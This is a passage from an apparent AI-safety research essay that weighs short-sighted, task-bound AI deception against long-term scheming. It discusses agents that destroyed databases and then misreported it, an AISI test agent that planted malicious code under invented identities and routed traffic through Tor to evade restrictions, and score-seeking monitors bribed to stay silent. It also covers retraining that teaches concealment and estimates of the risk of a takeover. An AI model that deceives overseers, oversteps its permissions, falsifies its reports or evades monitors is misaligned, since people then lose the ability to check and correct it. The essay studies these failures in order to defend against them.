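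It is unclear whether the agent lied about the rollback. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who said that backups existed and that the agent didn't have access to the proper internal documentation, which suggests it didn't know its statement was false. The statement also made the agent's mistake look worse than it was, which would be an odd lie for an agent seeking a high score. LatestLY also reports that the agent invented 4,000 users and misreported test results. These look more like episode-bounded deception because they make unfinished work appear finished. Most of the story comes from Lemkin's posts and the agent's own explanations, and a model's account of why it did something isn't reliable.

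The harm turned out to be reversible, but the agent's statement could have made it permanent. If Lemkin had accepted that the data was gone and started to rebuild, he might never have tried the rollback. He told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's account if he had known what he learned later. How much harm is irreversible therefore depends partly on what an AI tells people about the damage.

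In April 2026, a similar accident happened to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database in about nine seconds, causing 30 hours of disruption. This looks like a destructive error rather than a deception. The cloud provider, Railway, at first indicated it couldn't recover the database or any backups, but later restored the data, apparently in full (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026).

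No audit could have stopped the deletion, which took nine seconds. PocketOS was saved because Railway could still recover the data. Railway then broadened its policy of waiting 48 hours before carrying out a deletion, which protects customers who find out within that time. An agent that admits deleting something gives the customer time to act, but if it reports a successful clean-up, the 48 hours could pass before the customer finds out.

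### False identities and a software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a clear case of deception in pursuit of a harmful action. Agents in a test had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network, but in July 2026 one of them tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

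A member of the public, Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer that the proposed change contained a program for installing malware. According to SC Media (2026), the agent then used a second account to discredit him. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. If the maintainer had accepted the code, people could have run it before anyone removed it from the project, and removing it wouldn't have undone what it had already done on their computers.

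Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI attributes the deception to the agent's persistence in completing the task, so this is a real example of deception confined to one episode and aimed at a dangerous result. But an agent's work could outlast its run. AISI found that one agent had left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them.

AISI's monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, up to three days after the behaviour began, and AISI stopped the tests within an hour. By then, the maintainer's decision mattered far more than how quickly AISI responded. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

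AISI tested the agents under unusual conditions, with open internet access and without the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to exceed its instructions to solve the challenge, but it also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. AISI can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that the people it was dealing with were real.

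### Harm to patients and leaked data

Medical harm is often permanent, but in the 2026 medical cases it is harder to tell whether anybody was deceived or whether AI caused an injury. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, whose users chat with AI characters, over a character named Emilie. According to Michigan Public (2026), the lawsuit alleges that Emilie told a state investigator it was a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number. The investigator had described feeling sad and empty. When the investigator asked whether it could assess if medication might help, Emilie allegedly answered that this was within its remit as a doctor.

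The character's public description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." A user who treats the conversation as fiction isn't misled, but someone in distress might believe the licence number, and the chatbot could give both the same answer. The investigator wasn't a patient, so this conversation harmed nobody. A person who put off real treatment because of such a conversation could suffer harm that a later correction wouldn't repair.

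If surgical software showed a surgeon the wrong position, the injury could be as permanent as one caused by deception, but the cause would probably be an error, because a false position serves no obvious objective of the system. A Reuters investigation, summarised in Ground News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, counted at least 1,401 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration involving medical devices that use AI. At least 115 of them cited problems with software or algorithms. One device, the TruDi Navigation System, uses machine learning to assist ear, nose and throat surgeons. Its manufacturer, Integra LifeSciences, says that the reports show only that surgeons used the device, and that there is "no credible evidence" linking its AI to injuries.

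Leaked information can't be recalled either. At Meta, an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its advice on an internal forum without the engineer's approval. The Information reported that this led to sensitive company and user data being exposed to employees who weren't authorised to see it. Meta said that "no user data was mishandled". The agent's acting without permission doesn't show that it misled anyone, but the incident shows that posting an answer, which may look harmless, can cause harm through the people who read it.

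### One answer given to many people

A popular AI model can give the same misleading answer to many people before anybody notices. Suppose 10,000 companies ask how to configure a security system, and each has a 1% chance of getting a misleading answer that costs it $100,000. The expected total loss is $10 million. If the errors are independent, the number of companies misled will average 100 and nearly always be between 70 and 130. If every company gets the same answer from one model, there is a 99% chance that none of them loses anything and a 1% chance that they all do, at a total cost of $1 billion.

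The second situation is more dangerous, even though the average loss is the same. Security firms might be able to help 100 companies in the same week but not 10,000, so some losses that would have been reversible become permanent. The checks can also fail together, because an answer that gets past the standard check at one company will probably get past the same check at the others.

Shared errors are at least easier to catch, because any company that notices one can warn the rest. If each of the 10,000 companies has a 0.1% chance of noticing the problem on a given day, the chance that at least one does is more than 99.99%. The warning helps companies that haven't yet acted on the answer or can still reverse what they did.

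Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, because their answers vary with the wording of a question and from one attempt to the next. But deception aimed at a grader may be more consistent than ordinary error, since every instance has learned from the same rewards. One service can also reach many people. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* reports that Character.AI has more than 20 million users a month, though only some of them will talk to characters that claim to be doctors.

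The worst irreversible harm would be people losing the ability to correct AI at all. On the AXRP podcast, Christiano contrasted employees who embezzle a little money, and can still be replaced, with employees who seize the machinery their employer would need to replace them. A single false report is unlikely to cause such a loss unless a decision with stakes that high depends on it, such as whether to release a model far more capable than any before it.

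### Checking first and asking permission

People can check most AI output before they use it, and they can require approval for the riskiest actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions that customers' agents took with tools such as email and code editors. Of these actions, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

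If irreversible actions are this rare, developers can concentrate their checks on them. In the formula's example, if an approval step catches 99% of deceptions in the irreversible cases and the ordinary check still catches 90% in the rest, the expected loss becomes 0.01 × $10,000 + 0.1 × $9,900, or $1,090. That is almost as good as catching 95% of deceptions across all the work, and only one output in a hundred needs closer review.

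Anthropic's figures are less reassuring than they first appear. Its own model, Claude, classified each action separately, so it couldn't detect whether a series of reversible steps led to something irreversible. The 0.8% includes trivial cases, such as an email to a customer, but leaves out harm that follows when a person acts on a written answer. It also covers all actions, and the share could be higher or lower among deceptive ones.

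People also supervise less closely as the work gets harder. A person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced did so in more than 40%. The experienced users were still paying attention, since they interrupted it in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, but an interruption can't undo a nine-second action once it has finished.

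Approval is also a weaker safeguard when the approver does not understand the action. The Replit agent said it had run a command called "db:push", which somebody without technical training might have approved without realising that it could destroy data. If the agent writes its own description of the action, a false description can get through the approval step just as a false test report can get through an ordinary check. A safer system would show the approver the actual command and an independent forecast of its effects.

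Technical limits don't depend on the agent's honesty. Lemkin had told the Replit agent to make no more changes without explicit permission, and it ignored him. Masad responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones, so that a mistaken or dishonest agent couldn't reach the live data. AISI is adding finer controls on internet access to its hacking tests, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Such limits slow agents down and make them less useful, and very capable agents may get around them, as OpenAI's agents did before they reached Hugging Face.

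### What deception adds to error

An honest mistake can destroy a database or injure a patient just as a lie can. L and h in the formula are the same for both, which is a good reason not to treat deception as a special category of harm. A company that wants to reduce its losses might reasonably count false outputs and ignore motive. But deception can make b smaller, and T and r larger.

Training can shape a deceptive answer to pass the check, which can make it harder to spot than an honest error. In one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, the rate at which people rejected wrong answers fell from 53.3% to 29.8%. If b fell from 53.3% to 29.8% and everything else in the example stayed the same, the expected loss would rise by about 50%, from about $9,290 to $13,970.

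A second check may also help less against deception than against honest errors. If two reviewers each catch 90% of honest errors and miss the rest independently, together they miss only 1%. But an AI that knows what both reviewers look for can write something that satisfies both. The agent in AISI's test invented people who supported its code, so that the maintainer would think several people agreed.

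Deception can also delay discovery. If concealment increases the time to discovery, T, from 10 days to 30, the expected loss in the original example nearly doubles, from $1,990 to $3,970, before counting any added loss from backups that expire in the meantime.

Concealment can also expose an agent by leaving a trail that an honest error would not. The first sign AISI noticed was traffic through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub.

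People may discover episode-bounded deception sooner than a schemer's deception. If they found it after 2 days instead of 10, the expected loss in the example would fall from $1,990 to $1,198. Of that, $1,000 comes from the irreversible cases, which faster discovery can't reduce.

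## When people supply the long-term plan

An AI whose goals end with its task can still contribute to a plan that takes months if a person maintains it. An operator may direct the AI to deceive other people. An outsider may promise it what it wants in return for betraying the operator. Or an honest operator may base a long plan on reports that the AI has made to look good. An AI that never lied on its own initiative might be almost as useful to the operator in the first case, but in the other two, the AI's readiness to deceive causes most of the trouble.

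### Months of deception, one task at a time

Suppose a property company wants to stop a city from limiting rents. Every morning its software prompts a new AI instance to write 50 letters from invented tenants who oppose the limits, and gives it a file of the company's arguments and the names already used. After 180 days the city has 9,000 letters. No instance has written more than 50 or needed to know there would be more, because the company maintained the plan from one day to the next through the file. Each instance is a bounded service of the kind Drexler described, working for a customer who wants to deceive.

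Real campaigns have worked in much the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation against the Muslim Brotherhood that Anthropic linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operator used a master file to give Anthropic's Claude model the same mission in hundreds of sessions. The operator also ran about 300 fake social media accounts and had Claude write two statements, neither of which was to mention the Emirates, for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. In another case, operators linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude read roughly 8,400 posts by a real activist and then hold live political conversations with his contacts in his name. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not know that an AI was involved.

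Scammers can divide up a fraud too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating service, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted men in Indonesia. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist passed each man on to staff, who used ChatGPT to write messages pressing him for larger and larger payments. They also used it to produce daily reports listing how much they hoped to take from each victim. OpenAI thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but its main evidence is what the scammers typed, which it couldn't verify.

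In these cases the AI wrote falsehoods because the operator asked for them. Training a model not to mislead its own user wouldn't prevent this, because the model could do all of this work while being completely honest with the operator. A model that refused to write material meant to deceive third parties would be a bigger obstacle. One operator wanted Claude to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, to provoke action by the security forces. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which seems to have gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

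Most of the influence campaigns that Anthropic found reached few real people. A French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and most of those Anthropic identified attracted little visible interest. OpenAI traced six posts on X to a single request to ChatGPT. The most popular, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while the least popular, from an account with 827, had 57. AI makes the material easy to produce, but an operator still needs an audience. These figures cover only campaigns that the companies caught, and neither company can see everything that happens to the material after it leaves its service, so more successful campaigns may be missing.

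### An espionage campaign with human approvals

The best-known example of this division of labour is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work by itself. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to attacking, when to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

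The group's software divided each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own, gave them to different instances of Claude and kept track of the whole attack. The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. The instances didn't need to deceive anybody to take part, because the operators had deceived them. A perfectly honest model that believed the same story would probably have done most of the same work.

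A more honest model would have added little protection here. The length and intensity of the group's work eventually exposed it, and nobody could have noticed either by looking at one job. A developer has to look across many tasks to catch a plan, whether a person or an AI holds it.

Anthropic inferred the AI's share of the work from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but didn't publish the calculation. It could also see only what the group did with Claude. Still, the method seems to have spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) had already described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-written ransomware. By September 2026, the company was reporting that every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals, used a method like the espionage group's. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns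 targeting its Claude models* (2026) summarised the finding by saying that people often oversaw the work rather than doing it themselves.

### How much one conversation can change

A person with a long-term plan gains more from an AI that is good at changing minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI models with several groups of human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. They weren't told which they were talking to, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in their ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

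| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent about another eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have said in their place. This cut its lead to 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, about 55 words every 92 seconds. Without those limits, it wrote an average of 294 words in under a second.

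Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came from how much information it could supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had made things up.

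These results suggest that a campaign doesn't need an AI that is inclined to lie. The researchers had told the models to persuade by providing information, and the models varied widely in how accurate that information was. A careless model could serve a dishonest planner about as well as a deceptive model could. An honest and careful model could be just as persuasive when many true claims support the planner's side. Its honesty would matter most when the planner has a weak case, since it would run out of true claims while a less scrupulous model went on to make false ones.

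The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also change what people do. Participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, five to ten months after their conversations. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People who had discussed the charity about four and a half months earlier no longer gave detectably more. A planner who wanted a lasting change would probably have to keep going back to the same people. AI makes that affordable,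 but the study didn't test whether repeated conversations have a cumulative effect. The participants were also paid to take part and talked to strangers, whereas a real campaign must first get people's attention.

### Recruiting an AI that wants a high score

In the second case, an outsider supplies the long-term plan. Developers may find it easy to manage an AI that takes little to satisfy, as Mallen suggested, but he argues in his essay for Redwood Research that other people can use the same weakness. An AI that wants only a high score might help anyone who could plausibly give it one.

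Suppose a company uses an AI monitor to watch for theft of its data. A thief with an accomplice inside the company tells the monitor that they will soon control the records of its scores, and promises it full marks for keeping quiet. Let s be the monitor's estimate of the chance that they will succeed. If it reports them, it scores 0.9 if the company stays in control and 0 if the thieves win. If it keeps quiet, it scores 0.2 if the company stays in control, because somebody may notice the lapse, and 1 if the thieves win. Keeping quiet is better when

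0.2(1 − s) + s > 0.9(1 − s),

which is when s is above about 41%. The company can raise this to 50% by giving 1 for a report and 0 for silence. It can't raise it any further, because the thieves can offer and threaten exactly the same scores. A monitor that cares only about its score therefore sides with whoever it thinks is more likely to control the score.

In the example, the monitor's report wouldn't affect who wins. If a report would probably stop the theft, the monitor has much more reason to make one, so a warning is easier to get early than after the company has mostly lost control.

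The thieves' promise is believable because they could keep it just by changing a number. A schemer would be harder to recruit, since an outsider would have to offer it a real share of whatever it wanted and then trust it afterwards. Mallen thinks that, in the worst case, recruitment could make fitness-seekers behave as adversarially as schemers. The recruiter could be another AI. If one instance in a thousand developed a long-term ambition, it could promise the others high scores for their help, even if they didn't share its goal. In this way, instances that each care only about themselves might end up working for a single plan.

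Mallen also considers a stranger possibility, in which nobody contacts the AI. Whoever ends up in power could easily go back through old records and reward the actions that had helped them. An AI that foresaw this might serve the likely winner in advance. He calls this scenario plausible but quite uncertain. The incentive would affect only an AI that cares about rewards given long after its task ends.

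Mallen suggests several defences. Developers could satisfy the AI themselves and make their own continued control look likely. They could also train copies of it in situations that look identical, with rewards designed by different people, and release only the copy trained on the developers' rewards, hoping it will ignore everyone else's. They could check its reasoning for signs that it is thinking about other people's incentives. Mallen also mentions giving monitors false beliefs about an adversary's chances of winning, but expects bad side effects if developers did this to AIs whose strategic advice they relied on. Deceiving AIs this way would also undermine the trust that honest tests require.

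Developers want an AI to believe what they tell it about rewards, but that trust can also be a weakness, because an outsider who convincingly posed as a developer could exploit it. The espionage group used a false identity to get Claude's help and didn't need to promise it a reward.

The AI's own readiness to deceive accounts for much more of the danger here than in the espionage case. If the AI told its developers about every such offer, the thieves would fail, even if it cared little about next month. But the argument is mostly theoretical so far. Mallen proposes testing whether models deliberately trained to seek reward consider who will control their reward when deciding what to report.

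### A long plan built on flattering reports

In the third case, nobody intends any harm. Suppose a health ministry wants to vaccinate 80% of a region's children over two years. Each quarter, a new AI instance estimates the share of these children that clinics vaccinated that quarter. The true share is always 7%, but each instance reports 10% because the officials who rate its work prefer good news. After eight reports, the ministry's records show 80% and it closes the programme, when only 56% of the children have been vaccinated.

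Each instance exaggerated by three percentage points on one task and was not pursuing any goal for the programme as a whole. The ministry added the figures together and acted on the total. An occasional survey of children would have exposed the error early, but the ministry planned on the assumption that the reports were reliable. Work that only looks good is therefore dangerous to somebody planning years ahead, even if each report alone could do little damage.

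Something similar happened to the espionage group. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything it told them, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic attributes the false claims to hallucination, meaning that the model had no known intention to mislead, so they may not have been deception.

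The false claims partly protected the group's targets, which makes the total harm harder to estimate. The same unreliability would also hurt an honest planner, and probably more so when the work was hard to check. The attackers could test a password by trying it, whereas the ministry would have needed a survey.

Nearly all of the danger in the ministry's case comes from the AI's readiness to mislead, since an accurate service would have made the plan succeed or shown early that it was failing. Honest mistakes would probably have partly cancelled out over eight reports, but the AI's errors were all biased in the same direction, as were the omissions in the ten safety investigations.

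### Small groups and the seizure of power

At the extreme, a few people could use AI to take control of a country, a danger that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examined in 2025. Seizing power has usually required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, officials and analysts, any of whom might refuse or warn others. Part of the danger is that AI could replace many of them. Suppose a plot needs 200 people and each has a 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. If AI does most of the work and the plotters need only ten people, the chance falls to about 18%. These figures are invented, and real people influence one another, but fewer participants still means fewer chances for someone to expose the plot.

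AI has already replaced staff in some of the work that repressive governments need done. Anthropic reports that a Chinese unit collecting intelligence on religious affairs had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. A consultant working for Mali's security authorities used Claude to build a system that could intercept communications on all the country's mobile networks. Neither case was a seizure of power, and both governments could have hired more people instead.

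Persuasion could help a small group gain influence too. Hackenburg and colleagues write that the richest organisations could buy the most persuasive systems, or the companies that build the systems could decide which positions their models argue for. The companies could do this even if everybody had equal access. They also write that cheap persuasion might help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals, so the overall effect is uncertain.

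The AI could do all of this without deceiving the people it works for. It could carry out a coup by openly following orders, and an honest AI that always obeyed would be more useful to the plotters than one that kept misreporting its results. To protect against this, the AI would have to be willing to refuse. Claude did decline some requests in the surveillance cases, including several for covert interrogation. But copies of one model will often refuse or comply together, so they don't replace 200 people who each decide for themselves. Plotters who controlled the model could also try to train the refusals away.

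Deception would matter more if a company's leader had secretly trained its AI to serve them personally. The AI would have to pass as an ordinary assistant to everyone else for months or years. This would be strategic deception, even though a person wrote the plan. If the AI cared only about its score on the current task, the leader would have to give it a reason to stay loyal in every task, and a rival could try to offer it a stronger one.

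### What changes when a person does the planning

Human planners are slower than AI, there are fewer of them, and the law can punish them. A scheming AI running as thousands of copies would have none of these limits. This is a good reason to worry less about an AI without lasting goals, but the limits are loosening. If people do 20% of the work in an espionage campaign, the same staff could run about five campaigns in the time that one used to take. If they do 10%, they could run about ten, provided they have enough computing power and approvals don't pile up. An AI that also chose the targets and approved its own next steps would remove the limit set by staff time.

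The human steps also give other people a chance to interfere. An analyst may hesitate or quit, and investigators can trace accounts to a named person. Anthropic connected several operations to particular organisations because their staff mentioned their employers while using Claude. The law restrains planners less when they work for a government. In 2023 the US Department of Justice accused Chinese officers of harassing dissidents in the United States. More than two years later, according to OpenAI, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement was still asking ChatGPT to edit reports on similar work.

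People could also object that any tool can be misused, so we can learn little about AI deception from the three cases. This is mostly right for the espionage campaign, where an honest model would have made little difference. Harm of that kind shouldn't count heavily against short-sighted deceivers in particular. But the objection doesn't apply to the bribed monitor or to the ministry, whose plans would have been safer with a model not inclined to mislead them.

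Even when people misuse both, a long-sighted deceiver is more dangerous than a short-sighted one, because it can also pursue plans of its own. If the espionage group had used a schemer, the schemer could have carried out every approved step while keeping some of the stolen access for itself. The operators probably wouldn't have noticed, because they looked at its work for only a few minutes every few hours. Claude's false claims about passwords wasted the group's time, but a schemer's false claims could have steered the group toward targets the schemer wanted, with people approving each step.

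## Weighing likelihood against severity

A schemer could be more dangerous than a short-sighted deceiver and still account for less of the total risk, if training rarely produces schemers. The comparison needs two numbers for each kind of AI:

risk from a kind = P(training produces it) × P(catastrophe if it does).

Catastrophe here means human disempowerment.

### What the published estimates imply

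Woodruff's estimates for reward-seekers allow a rough version of this calculation. He gave a 55% chance that such an AI wants reward only on the current episode and a 45% chance that it wants reward beyond it. Let a be the chance of catastrophe from the on-episode kind and b the chance from the beyond-episode kind. The on-episode kind carries more total risk when

0.55a > 0.45b, which is the same as a/b > 0.82.

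If a beyond-episode reward-seeker had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, an on-episode one would need a chance above about 16%.

The 45% includes 20% for AIs that don't protect their goal during training. These should be easier to notice, but counting only the 25% for AIs that do protect it treats the others as harmless. That lowers the threshold to 0.25/0.55, or about 45%. If the others are half as dangerous as the AIs that protect their goals, the threshold is (0.25 + 0.10)/0.55, or about 64%.

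Whether all 45% or only the 25% count can change which kind contributes more risk. If a is 10% and b is 20%, the on-episode kind contributes 5.5 percentage points. The beyond-episode kind contributes 9 points if all 45% count and 5 points if only the 25% do. Woodruff thinks beyond-episode reward-seekers are probably significantly more dangerous, but he gives no figure for a or b.

His estimates also cover only AIs that want reward for its own sake, and schemers that want something else belong on the long-term side too. Let q be the probability that training produces a reward-seeker and s the probability that it produces some other kind of schemer, and assume that all the long-sighted kinds are equally dangerous. Their combined probability is 0.45q + s, which exceeds the 0.55q for on-episode reward-seekers if other schemers are more than a tenth as likely as reward-seekers. In that case, on-episode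 reward-seekers can pose more total risk only if they are more dangerous than schemers, which neither Carlsmith nor Mallen believes. But an AI that lies out of narrow habit, without wanting reward at all, would add to the short-sighted side.

The 55% may also be too high. Meinke has pointed out that the arguments for expecting training on ordinary text to favour goals tied to the current run could apply equally to goals about something in the real world. If he is right, the on-episode share is probably lower.

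A model's motives can change after release, which makes the two kinds of deception harder to separate. If one in four on-episode reward-seekers developed a lasting ambition during deployment and became as dangerous as a long-term deceiver, that change alone would make on-episode reward-seekers, on average, at least a quarter as dangerous as long-term deceivers. In his May 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Mallen counts catastrophes of this sort as risk from fitness-seeking, because preventing the original motive would have prevented them.

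Finally, a/b probably rises as AI becomes more capable. Mallen thinks short-sighted deception gives people "a wider window of relative safety", but not a permanent one. If a/b were 0.2 for systems of roughly human ability and 0.9 for much stronger ones, short-sighted deception would carry less total risk than long-term deception at first and more later, whichever threshold one used.

### Where the disagreement lies

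Carlsmith calls schemers the most worrying kind of AI based on how bad each kind would be if it arose. Mallen agrees with that comparison, but he thinks fitness-seekers are likelier and easier to defend against, so he wants people planning for catastrophic risk to take them very seriously. He thinks most of the risk from misaligned AIs that aren't schemers comes from four routes: work that only looks good, drift, manipulation by outsiders, and a takeover to secure a score. He doesn't claim that their combined risk exceeds the risk from schemers.

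Ease of defence matters even if schemers carry more risk. In the figures above, long-sighted AIs account for 9 points of risk and short-sighted ones for 5.5. If a research programme could halve the smaller risk but cut the larger by only a tenth, it would remove 2.75 points of short-sighted risk and 0.9 points of long-sighted risk. A funder could therefore agree with Carlsmith that schemers are scarier and still spend the next dollar on defending against short-sighted AIs.

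The main reason to expect task-bound deception to do most of the near-term harm is that it is already common. Mallen regards work that looks better than it is as a substantial risk today, and as the main near-term danger from fitness-seekers. The false test reports, the falsified entries in the Hugging Face incident and the invented identities in AISI's test are all consistent with attempts to finish a task or satisfy a scorer. But a schemer that hid successfully would not appear in the record until it acted, so the record is good evidence that short-sighted deception is common and much weaker evidence that schemers are rare.

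### How removing visible deception can leave hidden deception

The formula treats the two probabilities as separate, but developers may turn one kind of AI into the other. Carlsmith and Cotra both warned that training against one discovered fault might only teach an AI to hide it. Mallen, who credits Cotra with the general idea, calls the repeated version a "ratchet":

1. Training rewards some cheating, and a model learns to seek high scores. Developers eventually notice it cheating.
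2. Developers now have three bad options. They can release a model they know is misaligned, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind their competitors.
3. If they train against the warning signs, the model may lose the motive to cheat. But it may instead learn to disbelieve honest tests, or to care mainly about surviving inspection.
4. Developers inspect the model again. It passes if its motives have improved, and it also passes if it has learned to hide them. Otherwise it goes back for more training.

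Each round therefore keeps whatever the inspection can't detect. Suppose that each round of retraining has a 30% chance of fixing the model's motives, a 10% chance of teaching it to hide them and a 60% chance of changing nothing, so that the developers catch it again. If they continue until it passes, the chance that they end up with a hidden deceiver is

0.10/(0.30 + 0.10) = 25%.

By then, no model shows warning signs. If a model with corrected motives poses no risk, the overall risk has gone from a to 0.25b. Retraining has therefore made people safer only if the hidden kind is less than four times as dangerous as the visible kind. With a at 5% and b at 20%, retraining removes every sign of deception but leaves the overall risk at 5%. If better inspection cut the chance of teaching concealment to 2% a round, only about 6% (0.02/0.32) of the final models would be hidden deceivers. These figures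 are invented, and developers can't measure the real values because they can't tell a corrected model from a hidden deceiver.

Mallen's January 2026 essay for Redwood Research lists concealed reward-seekers, influence-seekers and schemers as possible results. An influence-seeker is a natural result because it wants developers to keep it, and that is what the selection process decides. In Bostrom's treacherous turn, the evidence looks reassuring until the end, but in Mallen's scenario developers see misalignment several times and go ahead because the AI's work is so valuable.

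He thinks a company that wasn't racing could, without exceptional difficulty, avoid training its models to beat its own tests. But if training keeps producing misaligned models, careful testing only keeps finding them, and the company still has no model it can safely use. Developers can also train models to beat their tests by accident. In an April 2026 post, Mallen and his co-authors reported that Anthropic had repeatedly trained against its models' written reasoning by mistake.

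### The model behind the argument

The ratchet argument rests on the behavioural selection model, which Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, described in December 2025. They treat an AI's behaviour as the product of many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the AI that influence what it does. A pattern gains influence when the actions it produces lead training or the developers to strengthen or keep it.

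Three versions of the login assistant could all report that every test passes, but for different reasons. One wants a high score. Another wants the company to release it so that it can gain power later. The third has no overall aim, only habits such as leaving failures out of summaries. If all three earn the same reward, the reward can't favour one over another. In the model's terms, a fitness-seeker wants selection itself or something that causes it, while a schemer wants something that results from selection.

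If behaviour in training doesn't determine which of these motives an AI develops, other influences must. Schemers have an advantage because an enormous variety of long-term goals would lead an AI to play along in training. But a schemer has to reason that reward is useful for something else, and training may exercise only the conclusion, "get the reward". The rest of the reasoning could fade, leaving an AI that just seeks reward. Habits learned from human writing and the simplicity of the goal also matter.

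In this model, concealment can be expected to win only once inspection becomes part of the selection process. AIs that reveal unintended motives on an honest test are then rejected, while influence-seekers and schemers remain. An AI with the motives its developers intended would also pass, but if the reward is flawed, it will have scored lower in training because it didn't cheat.

The argument needs several assumptions. Selection must be strong enough to find motives that do well, although real models often finish training without ever trying a trick that would have earned reward. A schemer must understand its situation, since one that mistakes a test for a real opportunity reveals itself. The order in which a model acquires its habits must not matter too much. For example, if an early penalty stops a model from ever trying a kind of cheating again, the reward available for a subtler version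 has no effect. Mallen and Shlegeris find such path dependence somewhat plausible and accept that it would make their model much less useful. They also expect that developers with vast amounts of AI labour might eventually shape an AI's motives directly rather than through its behaviour.

One reader praised the model as a summary of how people predict AI motives but objected that it omits reflection, which the reader expected to be a main influence on powerful AIs. Another doubted that the three categories reveal much about whether an AI will behave well after release. This critic also thought the most promising way to shape motives was to train AIs on written descriptions of good character, which seemed to fit the model poorly. Mallen replied that the model covers any process that selects patterns, including that one. The reply is fair, but a framework that fits almost any training method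 rules out little in advance, so experiments on its particular claims matter more.

### Two partial tests

In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can strengthen a hidden motive that it never rewards. They used 11,298 invented documents to teach the open model Kimi K2.6 to maximise the help it gives to all people over time and to treat rules as means to an end. Further examples taught it how monitoring works, always showing the same action with and without a monitor. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in three settings, each with a company rule that made it less helpful. In one, a sales agent had to push a paid plan on customers who needed only the free one.

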